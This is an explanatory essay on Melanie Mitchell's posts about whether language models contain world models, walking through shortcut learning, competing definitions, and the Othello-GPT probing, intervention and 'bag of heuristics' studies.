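# Melanie Mitchell's posts on whether language models have world models

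## What do Mitchell's posts ask, and what do they mean by a world model?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, published a two-part post called "LLMs and World Models" in her newsletter, *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, on 13 February 2025. She asks whether the training that produces large language models (LLMs) also produces world models inside them. An LLM is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. A world model is, roughly, an internal model of how some part of the world works, which a person or a machine can use to explain and predict. Mitchell sets out the dispute and its vocabulary in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell (2025) reviews experiments on networks trained on the board game Othello and concludes that claims of abstract world models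 in language models are "not yet supported by strong evidence".

### Next-token training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. For every token in a passage, the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them layer by layer using information from the tokens before it. The MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas explains in *Language Models as World Models* (2024) that the final numbers for the last token yield a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the network's weights to make that token more probable. This lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples and ratings of good answers, but the argument about world models is mostly about the earlier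 next-token training.

That formula refers only to text. But people write text about the world, and predicting it well can require more than information about which words tend to occur together. Andreas uses an old example in which Janet and Penny are shopping for a present for Jack. Janet proposes a top, and Penny objects that Jack already has one. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, continued the story with Jack getting a top and Janet saying again that she would buy him one. The continuation stayed on topic and had the right person speak next, but it made no sense. A network that kept track of who owned what would have predicted the text better, so training rewards keeping track.

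In *From task structures to world models*, the Yale researchers Yildirim and Paul (2023) argue that the need to compress might lead a language model to learn a world model. A network has too few weights to store all of its training text, so it has to compress the text, and a model of the processes behind the text would be a very good way to do that. But they acknowledge that there are many ways to compress a data set, and at the time they thought it took "a leap of faith" to suppose that language models recover causal models of the world.

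### Retrieval, shortcuts or a model

Part 1 gives three possible explanations of why language models perform so well. They may have memorised their training data and answer by recalling and adapting the closest material, which is usually called approximate retrieval. They may have learned a much larger and more detailed set of the shortcuts that earlier networks relied on, which work until the situation changes. Or they may have something like the robust models that people seem to use to understand the world and act in it.

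Mitchell mainly cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, for the view that language models have world models. Sutskever argues that text is "a projection of the world", and that a network trained to predict it accurately acquires "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of people, their circumstances and their motives. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) makes the slightly different claim that a language model recovers the compressed picture of the world that human writers have in their heads, because that picture produced the text.

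Mitchell cites Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, for the opposite view. They attribute the models' success largely to approximate retrieval. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning had gone further in a 2022 essay, writing that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long the training lasts. LeCun objects to the idea that text alone can supply a world model, but Quanta Magazine lists him among the prominent researchers who think advanced AI will need one.

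*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a 2022 survey of people working on natural-language processing. Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so the answers are weak evidence of what respondents thought the models of 2022 contained. Opinion may also have changed in the four years since, as models became much stronger.

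Much of the public argument uses a different term, "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors introduced in a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. It describes a language model as a system that strings words together from statistics about how they combine, without reference to meaning. The phrase does not appear in the running text of either of Mitchell's posts. It tends to turn the debate into a choice between parrot and world model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) starts from nearly the same choice, between a network that superficially mimics its data and one that models the process that generated them.

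That leaves out a network that does more than repeat its training data but has no world model. A learned shortcut can give right answers on inputs nobody has ever written down, which plain recall would not explain, and still fail once the cue it relies on no longer indicates the right answer. The three explanations therefore predict different results on new cases. Retrieval should falter wherever the training data contain nothing similar. Shortcuts should work on new cases as long as the cue holds, then fail abruptly. A world model should keep working without the cue. So a test made of new examples of a familiar kind rules out little more than crude memorisation.

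### How shortcuts fail

Mitchell takes her examples of shortcuts from the years before large language models. In one, researchers trained a network to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and it did well on photographs like those it had trained on. Then they noticed that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Rulers appeared more often with malignant lesions in their data, so a ruler was a good clue there, though it would be no help in a clinic that put one beside every lesion.

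Another case is the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that networks with high scores on this task were mostly checking for shared words. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge" and contains every word of it. "The actor was paid by the judge" also contains every word of it, but doesn't imply it. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in the standard training set that fitted the word-overlap rule and only 261 that broke it, so following the rule usually gave the right answer. They then generated thousands of sentence pairs on which this rule, or a narrower version of it, gives the wrong answer. Four networks, including BERT, then a leading language model, mostly scored below 10% on these pairs, where guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs in which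 the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first.

Separate tests suggested that BERT could still tell subjects from objects well enough. The network probably contained the information, but training on this task had not done enough to make the network use it. When McCoy and colleagues added examples like the ones BERT had failed on to the training set, it made fewer errors.

The remaining example is Breakout, the Atari game in which a player slides a paddle sideways to bat a ball at a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) tested game-playing programs on altered versions of it, one with an extra wall and another with the paddle in a slightly different place. Mitchell describes a network that had learned to play well from the pixels, but whose performance collapsed when the paddle was moved up or down by a few pixels, a change that would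 hardly affect a person. Apparently the network had never learned to pick out anything like a paddle or a ball. Kansky and colleagues' own program learned explicit cause-and-effect rules about objects, and it coped with the altered games without further training. The comparison somewhat favors their program, because a separate vision system found the objects for it. Still, the result illustrates how a causal model is supposed to help a program keep playing well when the layout changes.

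These failures don't settle what much larger networks do, a question Mitchell had already left open. In 2022 Mitchell and Krakauer framed the debate around "understanding" and raised three questions. Is it a category mistake to talk of understanding in a system that deals only in tokens? Do such systems form something like human concepts, and does scale improve those concepts? If they form none, could enormous systems of correlations do the same job, and would it then still make sense to call those correlations shortcuts? By 2025 Mitchell had narrowed the question about concepts to something an experimenter can look for inside a network. The question about correlations is harder to settle, because a large enough collection of rules might match a world model on every case anyone thinks to test. Mitchell and Krakauer allowed that this could be a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

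### Definitions, and the four conditions

The idea that minds contain models is old in psychology. Kenneth Craik suggested that people build small-scale models of reality and use them to anticipate events. Mitchell illustrates the idea with a photograph from her 2019 book, a street scene with a dog, a man and a woman on a cell phone. A person can quickly tell why everyone in it is behaving as they are and what will probably happen next. They can also answer questions about what the photograph does not show, such as what would happen if an approaching driver honked.

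Part 1 quotes three definitions from the research literature. The loosest, from Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), includes any internal representations that "simulate aspects of the external world". *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) requires the representations to preserve the causal structure of the environment, but only as far as the agent's tasks demand. Yildirim and Paul's definition, as Mitchell quotes it, is the strictest. It requires a world model to preserve the structure of real entities, relations and processes, at an abstract level and in "algorithmically efficient forms", to support relevant behaviour.

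Mitchell draws four conditions from these, which the game Breakout can illustrate. A world model captures causes, such as the ball turning round because it hit the paddle. It is abstract, or compressed, and so more than a large set of statistical associations. For example, it represents the paddle as the same object wherever it is on the screen. The agent can get answers from it without much work. It is also relevant to what the agent does, so a Breakout player's model can leave out the colour of the border.

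In a footnote, Mitchell gives a more formal definition from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. It defines a world model as a system that takes in the current state and an action and predicts the next state, or a probability for each possible next state: p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). In Breakout, the state would be where everything is and how the ball is moving, the action would be a move to the left, and the output would be the positions a moment later. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) traces the term to Ha and Schmidhuber, who in 2018 proposed training such a predictor so that an agent could plan with it. The designers of such systems decide where the world model sits and how it learns, so its existence is not in doubt. Mitchell's question arises for language models because nobody deliberately built a world model into them.

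*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, says that the term "world model" still has no universally accepted definition and that people now also apply it to video generators with no explicit notion of action. The company World Labs counts such generators as one type of world model in *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), but concedes that a city that looks flawless from above may fall apart when someone tries to drive through it. A good video generator is therefore not evidence either way on Mitchell's question.

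### Four models of the solar system

Mitchell also borrows a way of ranking models from Andreas's July 2024 blog post, "Language Models, World Models, and Human Model-Building". Andreas proposed ranking them by the questions they can be used to answer, with the solar system as the example.

| Model | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | How many planets are there? (if someone has stored the answer) | Anything that nobody has stored |
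| Map | Which planet is closest to the Sun? | If Mercury and Earth line up today, how will they stand tomorrow? |
| Orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets | When will the planets next stand in a line? | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun were 5% heavier? |
| Gravitational simulator | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun were 5% heavier? | What are Saturn's rings made of? |

Each step up the table makes the model more work to use. In the 2024 talk, Andreas points out that someone reading a map needs to do very little computation to get an answer. Someone using an orrery has to turn the crank until the planets are in the right starting position. The size and shape of Earth's orbit are also built into the orrery, so the user would have to take it apart and rebuild it to find out what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places. A simulator can handle that question, but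 only after the user has specified all the starting conditions in a much more complicated language.

A model can answer questions only when someone or something uses it, and it matters how much of the work that user does. A patient enough astronomer could forecast tomorrow's planetary positions from a bare list of past ones, but the understanding would then be the astronomer's. Mitchell leaves open what acts as the user inside a brain or a network. In a network it would presumably be the later layers, which use what the earlier ones have computed. Researchers who examine a network from outside add another user, the tool they use to read its activations. A powerful tool can do work that the researchers then credit to the network.

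Andreas placed the language models of 2024 somewhere between maps and orreries. He thought they moved towards harder questions only when they had extra computation, such as outside tools or room to write out intermediate steps. Mitchell similarly accepted some evidence of map-like and orrery-like models, but knew of little evidence for detailed causal simulation.

### Can the four conditions decide a case?

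The ruler shortcut meets three of the four conditions, since it is about as compressed as a rule can be, takes almost no computation to apply and bears directly on the network's task. It fails only the causal condition, because rulers do not cause cancer. A vast collection of such shortcuts would also fail on compression, but Mitchell does not say how many rules are too many, and that limit seems very hard to set.

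The causal condition therefore matters a lot, and Mitchell uses it in two senses. In Part 1, a model is causal if it captures what causes what. In Part 2, she accepts the Othello network's representation of the board as causal because changing it changes the network's predictions. A representation can affect predictions in this way without containing any information about causes. Li and colleagues discuss a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When researchers fixed that neuron's value at one, the network wrote favourable text, and at zero it wrote unfavourable text. The neuron clearly affected the text, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it held any information about why customers get annoyed.

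The other two conditions are looser still. Requiring relevance excludes very little, because what a network learns in training for a task is usually relevant to it. Whether a model requires little enough computation depends on the user, and this condition can conflict with causal depth. Yildirim and Paul note that a faithful model of physical processes may need as much computation as a language model does, and that a coarse one is enough for most purposes.

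Mitchell concedes in Part 2 that nobody has defined "world model" rigorously. She suggests asking what kinds of questions a given model should be able to answer, how hard it should be to extract the answers, and how far the model should enable the system that has it to adapt to new situations. Adaptation is not among the four conditions, though the Breakout player's failure to adapt is what showed that it lacked a world model. Adaptation is also the easiest of these to test without looking inside the network.

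Li and colleagues instead define a world model entirely by what is inside the network. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. Here w is the state of the living room, α is the camera that turns the room into input, and f₁ is the part of the network up to some layer. The modelling function φ maps the real room to a simplified description of it, in this case the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains that world model if some function g can recover that position from the activations, so that g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w), at least approximately. Both g and φ have to be simple, or the definition would be empty. An equally simple function must not be able to get the position directly from the camera image, because then the network need not have learned anything. Nor can such a function be able to get it from the output, because then the task itself would have required it. To count as causal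 in their sense, the position must also predict some aspect of what the network does. Perfect performance is not enough. They observe that one could write a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe board from a look-up table, and few people would say that it had a model of the game.

An experimenter can check most of this, which isn't true of Mitchell's four conditions. It is also easier to meet, because Li and colleagues ask for a map of the present state and deliberately leave out the effects of actions. They put no limit on how the network arrives at the map, so a network that pieced it together from thousands of ad hoc rules could pass. The same network would probably fail Mitchell's conditions because it would contain nothing abstract. People disagree about Othello-GPT, the small network trained only on Othello moves, partly because some are satisfied with the map while others also care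 how the network produces it.

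## Does a network trained on Othello moves represent the board?

Othello suits Mitchell's question because its "world" is small and anyone can check it. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a board with eight columns, A to H, and eight rows, 1 to 8. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Whoever has more discs at the end wins.

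Mitchell explains the rules with the opening E3, D3. The game starts with white discs on E4 and D5 and black discs on D4 and E5. Black plays E3, which traps the white disc on E4 against E5, so E4 turns black. White replies with D3, which traps the black disc on D4 against D5, so D4 turns white. The board now looks like this, with every other square empty:

| Row | Column D | Column E |
|---|---|---|
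| 3 | white | black |
| 4 | white | black |
| 5 | white | black |

Black moves next and has five legal moves, C2 to C6, each of which would trap a white disc in column D against a black one in column E. Later in the game, legal moves are much harder to work out from the list of past moves alone, because a disc can change colour many times and a single move can flip discs on the far side of the board.

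### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. Othello-GPT is a transformer, the layered type of network that language models use. It has eight layers, 512 activations per token at each layer and about 25 million weights, so it is tiny compared with a chatbot. Kenneth Li and two of these co-authors later proposed the definition of a world model that involves the robot vacuum cleaner.

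The network was trained only to predict the next token in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token stood for one of the 60 squares that start empty. The training data didn't include the board, the rules, or even the information that there are two colours and that C4 lies next to C5.

On new games, the network's top choice was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second version, trained on a much smaller set of about 140,000 championship games, chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues also trained a network on 20 million games that never opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, which recall of whole games can't explain, although shortcuts still might.

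### Reading the board with probes

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read one fact out of a network's activations, in this case what is on a particular square. They ran partial games through Othello-GPT and saved the activations at each layer for the latest move. For each of the 64 squares, they trained a separate probe to classify the square as black, white or empty from those activations. An ordinary program can work out the correct answers from the same moves. They used 80% of the examples for training and the rest for testing.

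The simplest kind of probe is linear:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of 512 activations, W contains 512 weights for each class, and b adds a constant to each class's total. (Li and colleagues print the formula without b.) Each activation changes a class's total at a fixed rate, whatever the other activations are, and softmax turns the three totals into probabilities. If a sum this simple gives the right answer, the network must already have done most of the computation.

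Even at the best layer, the linear probes got about 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for linear probes on an untrained network with random weights. Li and colleagues then tried nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer that computes intermediate sums and sets the negative ones to zero before combining them. At layer 7, these got only 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26.2% on the untrained network. Nonlinear probes on the championship network were less accurate, with an error rate of 9.4% at best.

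### Could the probe be doing the work?

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, called this work "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models" in an August 2023 letter, *Does AI Understand the World?* He had little doubt that models trained on human text build them too, but the experiment can't support a claim that broad. Mitchell writes that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was also impressed.

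Mitchell objected that a nonlinear probe is powerful enough to learn a computation of its own. If the activations contained only a compressed list of the moves so far, and no board, a sufficiently powerful probe could still decode the list and work out what is on a square. The probes, unlike Othello-GPT, had the true boards to learn from.

The untrained network is some evidence that the probe did not merely decode the move list. A network with random weights still passes on some information about the moves, but nonlinear probes of the same kind could not recover the board accurately from it. On the trained network, the error rate fell from 11.3% at the first layer to 1.7% at the seventh, whereas a probe that merely decoded the move list would presumably gain little from the later layers. Neither comparison is decisive, because training might have made the record of the moves tidier or left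 partial results that a probe could complete.

The paper's interventions are harder to explain away, and Part 2 mentions them only in a footnote. Researchers intervene by changing a network's activations to see whether its output changes as they predict. Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They repeated this at each layer from the fourth onwards because later layers otherwise tended to restore the original disc. Then they had the network predict a move.

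If the edited board had six legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's six most probable moves and counted the illegal ones plus the legal ones it had missed. Across 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors. When they left the activations alone and scored the predictions against the same edited boards, it averaged 2.68. The probe guides the edit but takes no part in the prediction, so if the board existed only in the probe, the network's moves would have no obvious reason to fit the edited board.

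Li and colleagues also edited squares one at a time to see which ones affected a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal.

Neel Nanda, a researcher now at Google DeepMind, was wary of the method because such a powerful search can push activations far from anything that occurs in normal use. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda still judged the result very strong evidence that the network used what the probe had found. But it seemed wrong to Nanda that finding it took such complicated tools.

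### Mine, yours and empty

Nanda noticed a neuron in Othello-GPT that seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2, but only on odd-numbered moves. On even-numbered moves, it responded to the same pattern with the colours reversed. This makes sense for a network that has to predict both players' moves, since the rules are the same for each. Nanda therefore relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", and trained linear probes on those labels instead.

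Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested this on 1,000 held-out games. Linear probes with the new labels were right about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 75% with the old labels. The network and its activations were the same in both cases.

"Mine" means the colour of the player about to move. Mitchell describes it as the colour of the player who has just moved, but in Nanda's post black discs count as "mine" when it is Black's turn. The mix-up doesn't affect the result, because a linear probe is equally accurate with the two names swapped. After E3 and D3 it is Black's turn, so the discs in column E are "mine" and those in column D are "yours". The labels reverse after each move, so the label of the disc on E5 has changed every turn, even though the disc has been black since the start.

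The old labels failed for a simple mathematical reason. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and 0 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if it is Black's turn and 0 if it is White's. The disc is black if m and t are equal, and white if they differ. In logic, "white" is the exclusive-or of m and t. To read the colour from m and t, a linear probe would need numbers a, b and c that make am + bt + c positive for every black disc and negative for every white one:

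- Black discs (m = t = 1, or m = t = 0) require a + b + c > 0 and c > 0. Adding these gives a + b + 2c > 0.
- White discs (m = 1 and t = 0, or m = 0 and t = 1) require a + c < 0 and b + c < 0. Adding these gives a + b + 2c < 0.

They can't both be true, so no such numbers exist. The 75% figure also makes sense. About half the squares are empty in an average position, and whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about three-quarters of the time.

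A nonlinear probe can easily compute an exclusive-or, and Nanda suspected that Li and colleagues' probes had learned to compute one. Before the result was known, Olah had apparently made a similar prediction, that the nonlinear probe was doing a computation on top of a linear representation. Mitchell's objection was therefore partly right, because the probe did some of the computation. But it did only the small last step of converting "mine" and "yours" into colours, and did not compute the board from the moves.

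### Editing a single square

The linear representation makes interventions much simpler. Nanda and colleagues took the direction in the activations that the probe associates with, for example, "mine" on a certain square, and added a multiple of it at each layer:

x′ = x + αd

Here x is the original list of activations, d is the direction and α sets the size of the change.

In the position after E3 and D3, for example, such an edit could change D4 from "yours" to "mine", which makes it black. Black could then no longer play C4, because there would be no white disc between C4 and E4. But D2 and D6 would become legal, because each would trap a white disc against D4. If the network uses these activations, the edit should remove C4 from its predictions and add D2 and D6. Otherwise, the predictions would stay at C2 through C6.

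In 1,000 tests of this kind, Nanda and colleagues found an average of 0.10 errors with the edit, compared with 2.72 without it. When they erased a disc instead of flipping it, the averages were 0.02 and 2.73. This simple addition worked at least as well as the elaborate search in the original paper. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found linear representations of the board in Othello networks, and editing these representations changed the networks' predictions. The networks apparently start using the board about halfway through their layers.

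These results answer an objection that a reader posted under *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. The reader pointed out that any sequence of moves leads to one particular board, so the statistics of the moves should be perfectly correlated with the board. Finding the board in the activations therefore might not show that the network had learned anything except statistics. This is a good objection to evidence from probes alone, but an intervention breaks the correlation. In the example, the input is still E3, D3, which puts a white disc on D4, while the edited activations represent a black one. In the tests, the network's predictions followed the edited activations.

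The edited board in the example could not occur in a real game, because White always has at least three discs after two moves, and here White has two. Li and colleagues ran a separate set of 1,000 tests on boards that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. No training game could have contained statistics about what follows such a board. Kenneth Li makes this point in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* with a parable about a crow that overhears Othello games and lays out the position in birdseed. If a prankster rearranges the seeds and the crow then calls out a move that is legal only in the new position, the crow must be using the seeds. The tests also count against the idea that the activations hold only a compressed list of moves, since no legal list of moves produces these boards.

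A successful edit shows that the network uses its representation of the board, but it may use something else as well. From about the thirtieth move onwards, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the one where they could read the complete board. They suggest that the network has a simpler method for crowded boards, where a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves. Edits made in the second half of the game still worked, with 0.11 errors against 1.99, so the network probably combines this method with its representation of the board. The edits also don't show whether the later layers work out the legal moves from the board using a general rule or many special ones.

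### Chess, mazes and seven language models

Mitchell also points to similar evidence from chess and mazes. In 2021 Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on chess moves and found that it seemed to track the board, but they did not look for a representation of the board inside it. In 2024 Adam Karvonen found a linear representation of the board in a network trained on records of real games, along with an estimate of the players' skill. Spies and colleagues found representations of the connections between squares in networks that solve mazes, and changed the networks' behaviour by editing those representations. Nanda notes that chess is in one way an easier test than Othello, because the pieces never change colour.

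*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the Othello work to seven language models, from GPT-2 to the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard then compared the models in pairs instead of training probes. They looked for a linear mapping from one model's final-layer activations to the other's and measured how closely the two sets aligned. The similarity scores ranged from 69% to 97%, which they consider considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier papers provided.

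This evidence is certainly broader, because it no longer depends on one small network, but it doesn't seem stronger. Two models trained on the same games could resemble each other because they had learned the same statistics about moves, and the similarity scores involve no comparison with the actual board. The models in this comparison had also learned from only 20,000 games each. Those trained on random games still chose illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time, so they can hardly have been tracking the board accurately.

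Yuan and Søgaard found that the models tend to represent neighbouring squares in similar ways, which suggests that they had learned something about the layout of the board, but this is different from representing which discs are on it. Their main experiments also include no interventions, so the edits by Nanda and colleagues remain better evidence that a network uses a representation of the board to choose its moves.

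### Mitchell's revised view

Nanda's result changed Mitchell's mind about the probes. She and some collaborators tried to disprove it and failed, and in 2025 she was still "quite impressed". Part 2 doesn't describe what they tried, so it is hard to say how demanding the test was. Their failure is still some evidence for the result, because Mitchell had seen the weak point in the original paper and was looking for another.

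Mitchell now accepts that Othello-GPT's representation of the board meets two of her four conditions, because it is causal and relevant to the task. She thinks nobody has yet shown it to be abstract or efficient to use.

Mitchell's doubt about how much computation is needed seems too strong if it concerns reading the board from the network. A single weighted sum of the network's activations is enough to find out what is on a square, and Mitchell writes that if linear probes can read a representation, it could be used to answer questions about the board as easily as an orrery can be used to answer questions about the planets. Her doubt makes more sense if it concerns how the network works out the board from the moves, and whether it does so with anything as compact as the rules of Othello. A probe can't settle that, because it reads only the result of that computation.

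## Did the network learn a model or a collection of local rules?

In mid-2024 Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, four students in a training program under Nanda, tried to find out how Othello-GPT computes the state of the board from a list of moves. Mitchell bases much of her argument on their interim report, a blog post titled "OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics". A heuristic here is a narrow rule that is usually right. A bag of heuristics is a large collection of such rules that together usually give the right answer, without a compact general method.

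### How the students tied neurons to rules

A neuron in this network computes one number from the activations and, depending on that number, adds a fixed list of numbers back to them. The students compared that list with the directions that linear probes use to read "mine", "yours" and "empty" on each square, to find which squares' labels the neuron changes. They also looked at when the neuron fires and traced which earlier parts of the network switch it on or off.

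One neuron in the second layer fires when a player has just played A4 and discs are already on B4 and C4, and it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". A neuron in the first layer suppresses it if B4 does not appear before A4 in the list of moves. Mitchell quotes a separate rule that B4 is empty in that case. This rule has no exceptions, because B4 starts empty and only a move there can fill it.

The students treated each neuron in the second half of the network as a detector for patterns that make a particular move legal. They found 610 neurons that detected such patterns almost perfectly across 60,000 positions. Turning off neurons like these in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average, though the probabilities for other squares hardly changed. A small effect makes sense if many neurons contribute to the same prediction. Some other neurons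 responded mainly to the move number, which helps predict legal moves because corners are rarely playable early in a game.

The students also saw the labels of squares switch back and forth from layer to layer, as would happen if the network were combining many unreliable rules. They conjectured that it computes "mine" and "yours" "by aggregating many heuristic rules", but could not rule out that it also had a single compact algorithm.

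### One rule in two positions

Suppose Black plays A4. White moves next, so "yours" now means black. Here are two possible versions of row 4 just before the move:

| Position | B4 | C4 | D4 | E4 | F4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule is right | white | white | black | black | empty |
| Rule is wrong | white | white | white | white | empty |

In the first position, playing A4 traps the discs on B4 and C4 against D4 and turns them black, so all three squares are now black, as the rule predicts. In the second, the line of white discs ends at an empty square, so A4 traps nothing in the row. The move is legal only because it traps a white disc on B5 against a black one on C6. B4, C4 and D4 stay white, so the rule is wrong about all three. The neuron still fires because it responds only to whether B4 and C4 have discs on them.

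The network can still get the board right because each label depends on a sum. For C4, the contribution of the neurons is:

score = Σⱼ aⱼ(vⱼ · d)

Here aⱼ is how strongly neuron j fires, vⱼ is the list of numbers it adds, and d is the direction that separates "yours" from "mine" on C4. A positive score means "yours". Suppose the A4 neuron contributes +3. In the second position, a neuron that detects the open end of the line and another that detects White's recent capture of C4 might each contribute −2. The total is −1, so C4 correctly comes out as "mine". These numbers and the two opposing neurons are invented, but the students did observe this kind of correction. When the A4 neuron misfired, the network took more layers to get B4 and C4 right.

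### From local rules to epicycles

Mitchell's argument from the study has three steps:

- Othello-GPT computes the board with a large number of local rules.
- Such a collection is neither compact nor transferable. It is specific to ordinary Othello and would not adapt easily to, for example, a 10×10 board.
- The network's representation is therefore more like Ptolemy's epicycles than like an orrery.

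Ptolemy, a second-century astronomer, described the planets as moving on small circles, called epicycles, whose centres moved along larger circles. His system predicted their positions fairly well, but the circles did not correspond to anything in the solar system. Mitchell accepts the comparison only if the students' conjecture is correct.

The evidence for local rules is strongest for the step from the board to the legal moves, but Mitchell's argument depends more on the step from the moves to the board. For that step, the students traced one rule in detail and inferred much of the rest from the swinging labels. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, also cite later work by a researcher named Maar, who found circuits that carry changes of ownership forward from move to move and do not work by rules of this kind. So local rules probably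 explain part of the network's computation, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it.

A large number of rules also does not rule out a compact method. The students counted 1,036 board patterns that make a move legal, and one short rule generates them all. If there are d squares between a new disc and the edge of the board in some direction, the disc can trap from 1 to d − 1 discs in that direction. Adding up these possibilities for all 64 squares and eight directions gives exactly 1,036. (A 10×10 board would have 2,256.) A network with a separate detector for each pattern might therefore be applying the general rule one case at a time.

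The network's design gives a good reason for the general rule to be written out as separate cases. A game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers, so it can't update the board one move at a time as a person would. An early layer also can't use what a later layer computed about the previous position. A commenter under the students' post compared this to a circuit that adds numbers in parallel, in which each component does something trivial and the addition comes from how they are combined. But the A4 rule doesn't fit this explanation very well, because it is sometimes wrong, which a correct case of the general rule would never be. The students also found that it did not carry over to other parts of the board.

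The 10×10 board illustrates well what Mitchell means by abstraction, but she reports no such test, and the test wouldn't work on Othello-GPT as it stands because the network has tokens for only 60 squares. Researchers would have to add tokens, train it on the larger game, and see whether it learned faster than a new network. Failure would also be ambiguous, since even a compact program fails on a larger board if the programmer has fixed the board size at 8×8.

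The comparison with epicycles is looser still. Ptolemy's system needed only a few circles per planet and gave positions for any date, so people could use it to answer many of the questions that an orrery can. Its main fault was that it had the Sun and planets orbiting the Earth, whereas Othello-GPT usually represents the discs in the right places.

### What the network represents and how it computes it

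Everything the students found is compatible with Othello-GPT having a world model. One network might compute the board with a compact rule and another with thousands of heuristics, yet both could represent the same board in the same activations, and their later layers would use it in the same way. Both would meet the robot-vacuum definition of a world model from Li and colleagues. They describe Othello-GPT as having an internal world model but also using brittle heuristics, so the world model explains only part of its behaviour. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further and claims that the network has a model of the rules, which is the part the heuristics put in doubt.

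This reply works for the current position but is weaker on how moves change the board. Mitchell wants a world model to capture causes, and the main causal fact in Othello is that trapped discs change colour. A network that works this out from rules like the A4 one may represent the current board well while capturing only some of how it changes. Errors in those rules can also make its representation of the board wrong, most likely in positions unlike those in training. How much the heuristics matter therefore depends on how well the network performs in such positions.

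### Later tests on board games

In November 2025, Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron, using the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move to predict how strongly the neuron fires. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

They then picked two different patterns that make the same move legal, and turned off the neurons that their trees linked to one pattern. For squares outside the central 4×4 block, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions with the other. So the neurons do roughly what the trees describe, but the network usually has other ways to find the move. This favours the heuristics explanation of how the network picks legal moves.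 It is weaker evidence about how the network computes the board, because the trees start from the board. The evidence is also not fully independent, since Karvonen and Rager worked on both studies.

In *MetaOthello*, first released in February, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks of the same design on two games at once. In one variant, a move that traps four discs flips only the two at the ends. Another keeps the normal rules but scrambles which token stands for which square. Editing the board in one game with a probe from the other worked nearly as well as using the matching probe. In the scrambled version, the two sets of probe directions initially had a similarity of only 0.03. A single rotation in each layer raised it to 0.98, while random directions reached only 0.68.

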